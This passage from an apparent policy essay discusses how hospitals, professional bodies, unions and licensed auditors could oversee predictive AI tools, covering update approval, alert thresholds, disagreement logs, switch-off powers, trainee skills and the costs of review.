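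| Approve updates | Written notice, a comparison of the old and new versions on the same patients, and a right to keep the old one for a fixed period | Time to make the comparison |
| Log disagreements | A log that the hospital owns and that records the version and threshold behind each output | A promise not to discipline staff for honest entries |
| Switch the tool off | No exit fee, no further charges while it is off, and records software that works without it | A person on duty with the authority to do it, and a procedure to fall back on |

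A committee can rarely change a training target, but it can refuse to buy a tool with a bad target or ask the vendor for a different one. The vendor of the cost-based risk score tested a better target with the researchers who had exposed the problem. A small hospital asking alone would probably not succeed, so hospitals have a reason to ask together.

Thresholds are easier to settle, and committee members don't have to agree exactly on how bad a missed illness is. In the invented sepsis example, a threshold of 50 does the least harm if one missed case is as bad as any number of false alarms from about 5 to 38. A nurse who says 8 and a doctor who says 30 should therefore choose the same threshold. If one of them says 3, they have a real disagreement about values, which is better discussed in the committee than left to the vendor's engineers. The committee should include some of the nurses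 who will answer the alerts, because they know what other work they would have to leave undone to do so.

Most US hospitals that use predictive AI already report some local testing, but the tests need enough cases to inform a choice. Fifty are too few, as the small hospitals in Mass General Brigham illustrate. With 200 cases, a measured catch rate of 60% would mean a true rate of about 53% to 67%. A hospital that sees 50 cases a month would need to run the tool silently for about four months to reach 200, so a contract that allows only a 30-day trial would not be enough.

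Suppose that an update makes a tool raise 180 alerts per 1,000 patients at a threshold of 50, up from 135. At ten minutes each, the extra alerts add seven and a half hours of work that nobody chose. Running both versions on the same patients beforehand would reveal the increase, and the committee could then adjust the threshold or decline the update. Urgent security fixes need an exception, since a known vulnerability shouldn't have to wait for a committee meeting. Vendors will want to charge for maintaining old versions or limit how long they maintain them.

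A log of disagreements with an AI tool is useful only if busy staff fill it in. Health professionals told the MHRA that safety incidents go unreported partly because of workload, and some didn't know that its Yellow Card reporting scheme covers AI devices. A button beside the tool's output would get more reports than a form on another system. The log should also include patients who became ill without an alert, because a record of disagreements with alerts would miss them.

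The committee should decide in advance what would make it stop using a tool, for instance if it catches fewer than half of cases, because people who spent months choosing a product may be slow to admit that it has failed. Faults can also appear overnight, so someone on duty must be able to switch the tool off without calling a meeting.

A committee with all five powers could still approve everything it reviews, and its approval would make a poor tool look safe, as Green warned about human reviewers. Having to publish its reasons and test results would make it harder for the committee to approve everything. The authority belongs to the committee as a group, so an individual nurse still can't change the threshold, but can take a complaint to colleagues who can.

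### Law, audit and nursing

Professional rules often give people duties when they use a tool but no power over it. In Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, the American Bar Association, the largest US lawyers' organisation, told lawyers who use generative AI to understand a tool's abilities and limits, protect clients' confidential information, and check the output as closely as the task requires. It also said that those who manage other lawyers must set clear policies on using the technology. Nearly all of this adds to lawyers' duties. A partner who distrusts a tool can decide not to buy it, but a junior lawyer whose firm has bought it has to check its output in whatever time the firm allows.

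Professional duties can still help someone resist an employer. If a medical licensing board ruled that signing an insurance denial without opening the patient's file was misconduct, a doctor in the position of Cigna's reviewers could refuse to sign fifty denials in ten seconds and point to the rule. The employer couldn't easily replace that doctor with a more obliging one, because the rule would bind every licensed doctor. The board would have to enforce the rule against the company's medical managers too. Otherwise reviewers would only be caught between the board's rule and their managers' orders. A code that says "use your professional judgement" wouldn't have the same effect, because Cigna could claim that its doctors had used their judgement.

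The regulator of solicitors in England and Wales has tried approving a whole service. In 2025 it authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help people recover small debts through the courts. The regulator checked how the firm would protect confidential information and control the risk of invented content. The system can't propose case law, which language models are prone to invent, and it needs the client's approval before taking a step. Named solicitors are accountable for its work. The people accountable for the service also run it, and the regulator reviewed important settings before any client saw an output. This kind of approval is much easier for small debt claims than for a hospital with dozens of products from different vendors.

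Audit firms have more control over their tools than most hospitals do, but they have not always checked whether the tools work. In June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, reviewed how the six largest firms approve automated tools, including some that use AI. The firms had processes for certifying a tool before use, but they generally did not formally monitor its effect on audit quality. Some tracked how many teams used a tool, which doesn't show whether those teams caught more errors. Hospitals could easily make the same mistake if their committees stopped checking a tool once they had approved it.

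Unions can negotiate rights for employees that a professional code doesn't give them. In November 2025 the union for nurses at the University of California announced an agreement that it said would involve nurses in selecting, designing and validating new technology, including AI. In New York City, the nurses' union said the contracts that ended a large strike in early 2026 contained safeguards on AI. If an employer breaks such a term, the union can usually take the dispute to an arbitrator, whereas a nurse who cites a professional code to a manager may have no such remedy.

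How much authority a union contract clause gives nurses depends on its wording. A promise to "consult" nurses still lets the hospital buy a tool they object to. A clause that protects nurses from discipline for reasonable overrides gives them authority they can use on a night shift, and similar protection would have helped the Polish job-centre advisers whose managers discouraged overrides. A seat on the purchasing committee matters most for settings that no override can correct. The vendor isn't a party to the union's contract, so the hospital's contract with the vendor has to match it. A hospital can't keep a promise to give nurses a say over updates, for example, if it has bought software that updates itself.

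### A licensed profession of AI auditors

Many hospitals, courts and agencies will never have the staff to test a model. Licensed AI auditors could do it for them, much as accountants check a company's books. An auditor bound by confidentiality could examine a formula that the vendor won't publish. Houston's school district never managed to arrange such a review. An auditor who approved a bad tool could also lose their licence.

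If vendors choose and pay their auditors, an auditor who finds fault may not be hired again. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck a sample of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Auditors of AI tools face the same conflict of interest, although a sepsis score is more complex than a smokestack reading. A fund paid for by all vendors could employ them in the same way.

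Auditors would also need to agree on what to measure, such as which definition of sepsis to use. A national certificate couldn't set one threshold for every hospital, because the right threshold for Epic's alert differs so much between them. An auditor can tell a hospital how many of its patients each threshold would miss. If the auditor also picks the threshold, an outside company is still making that choice, as it was when the vendor did.

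### Teaching people who have always had the tool

All these arrangements depend on some professionals being able to tell when a tool is wrong. Allegheny County's screeners often could, but they had learned the job before the tool existed. The next generation may not have that advantage, and in the mammography experiment the least experienced radiologists were the most easily misled. Trainees might never acquire the skills that experienced doctors, such as those in the study of Polish colonoscopies, might lose.

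Hospitals could have trainees record their own reading of some cases before seeing the tool's. If a trainee radiologist did this for eight of 40 scans a day, and each took three extra minutes, it would add 24 minutes to the day's work. A hospital under pressure has little reason to give up that time, particularly if the trainee will soon work somewhere else. Professional colleges are better placed to require this practice because they set examinations and training requirements. They could set a minimum number of unaided cases and examine candidates with and without the tool.

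The skills worth protecting this way are those that someone needs when the tool fails or the patient is unusual. Training about AI doesn't replace these skills, because a doctor can understand automation bias and still not recognise early sepsis. If a tool reliably does a task better than people and nobody will need to do it by hand, the 24 minutes would be better spent on something else.

### Cost, self-interest and delay

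Committees use a lot of staff time. Twelve people meeting for two hours a month spend 288 hours a year before any testing, and with 20 tools to oversee they can discuss each for only 72 minutes a year, so they will have to concentrate on the tools that could do most harm. A small clinic can't do even this. It could rely on a larger neighbour's tests, though these may not fit its patients, or use standard contract terms that a professional body had negotiated for everyone. Public bodies and accreditors can also share some of the work. The NHS has been trying out an AI readiness checklist with health and social care providers. In the US, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, has issued guidance with an industry coalition, according to DHInsights' *Joint Commission, CHAI release first guidance on responsible AI use in healthcare* (2025). An accreditor's guidance gives a small hospital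 something to cite when a vendor refuses a request, though a requirement would give it a stronger case.

Professionals also have their own interests. A radiologists' college that demands a human reading of every scan is protecting both patients and radiologists' jobs, and the AMA's liability proposal would benefit its own members. Most bail judges did worse than the tool they overrode, so giving professionals more authority doesn't necessarily improve decisions. A fair committee would count missed cases and false alarms for unaided staff as well as for the software. It should also include people whose jobs are not at stake, such as patients.

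Caution can also lead to deaths. If a tool would save one patient a month, six patients it could have saved would die during a six-month review. In their foreword to MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), the commission's chairs say that healthcare staff would welcome AI help with routine tasks that get in the way of good care. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from Cambridge University's AI initiative, ai@cam, argues that we often don't have to choose between regulation and innovation, because much of the hoped-for innovation can't happen without institutions people trust. That may hold over ten years, but it doesn't help the patients who are waiting during the review. Supervised early use is better than a long delay, provided that someone can stop it quickly. A committee could also spend a week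 reviewing a tool that tidies up letters and months reviewing a sepsis alert.

### What has been tested

The studies of the Optum and Epic scores are good evidence that the settings matter, but they don't show that a committee of professionals would choose better settings than a vendor. A committee at Michigan Medicine picked the threshold for Epic's first sepsis alert, and the alert still missed most sepsis cases there.

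Much less evidence supports the arrangements themselves. The Gujarat experiment supports independent payment of auditors, but it took place in a different field. The UK commission's recommendations and the recent nursing contracts are too new to have shown results. The Financial Reporting Council's review described what firms do but did not test whether monitoring improves audits.

The UK can still find out, because it hasn't yet given hospitals the toolkit the commission recommended. It could supply the toolkit and standard contract terms to randomly chosen hospitals first and to the others a year later. Researchers could then compare how many cases the tools missed, how many false alarms each nurse handled, and how long a faulty update stayed in use before someone switched it off.
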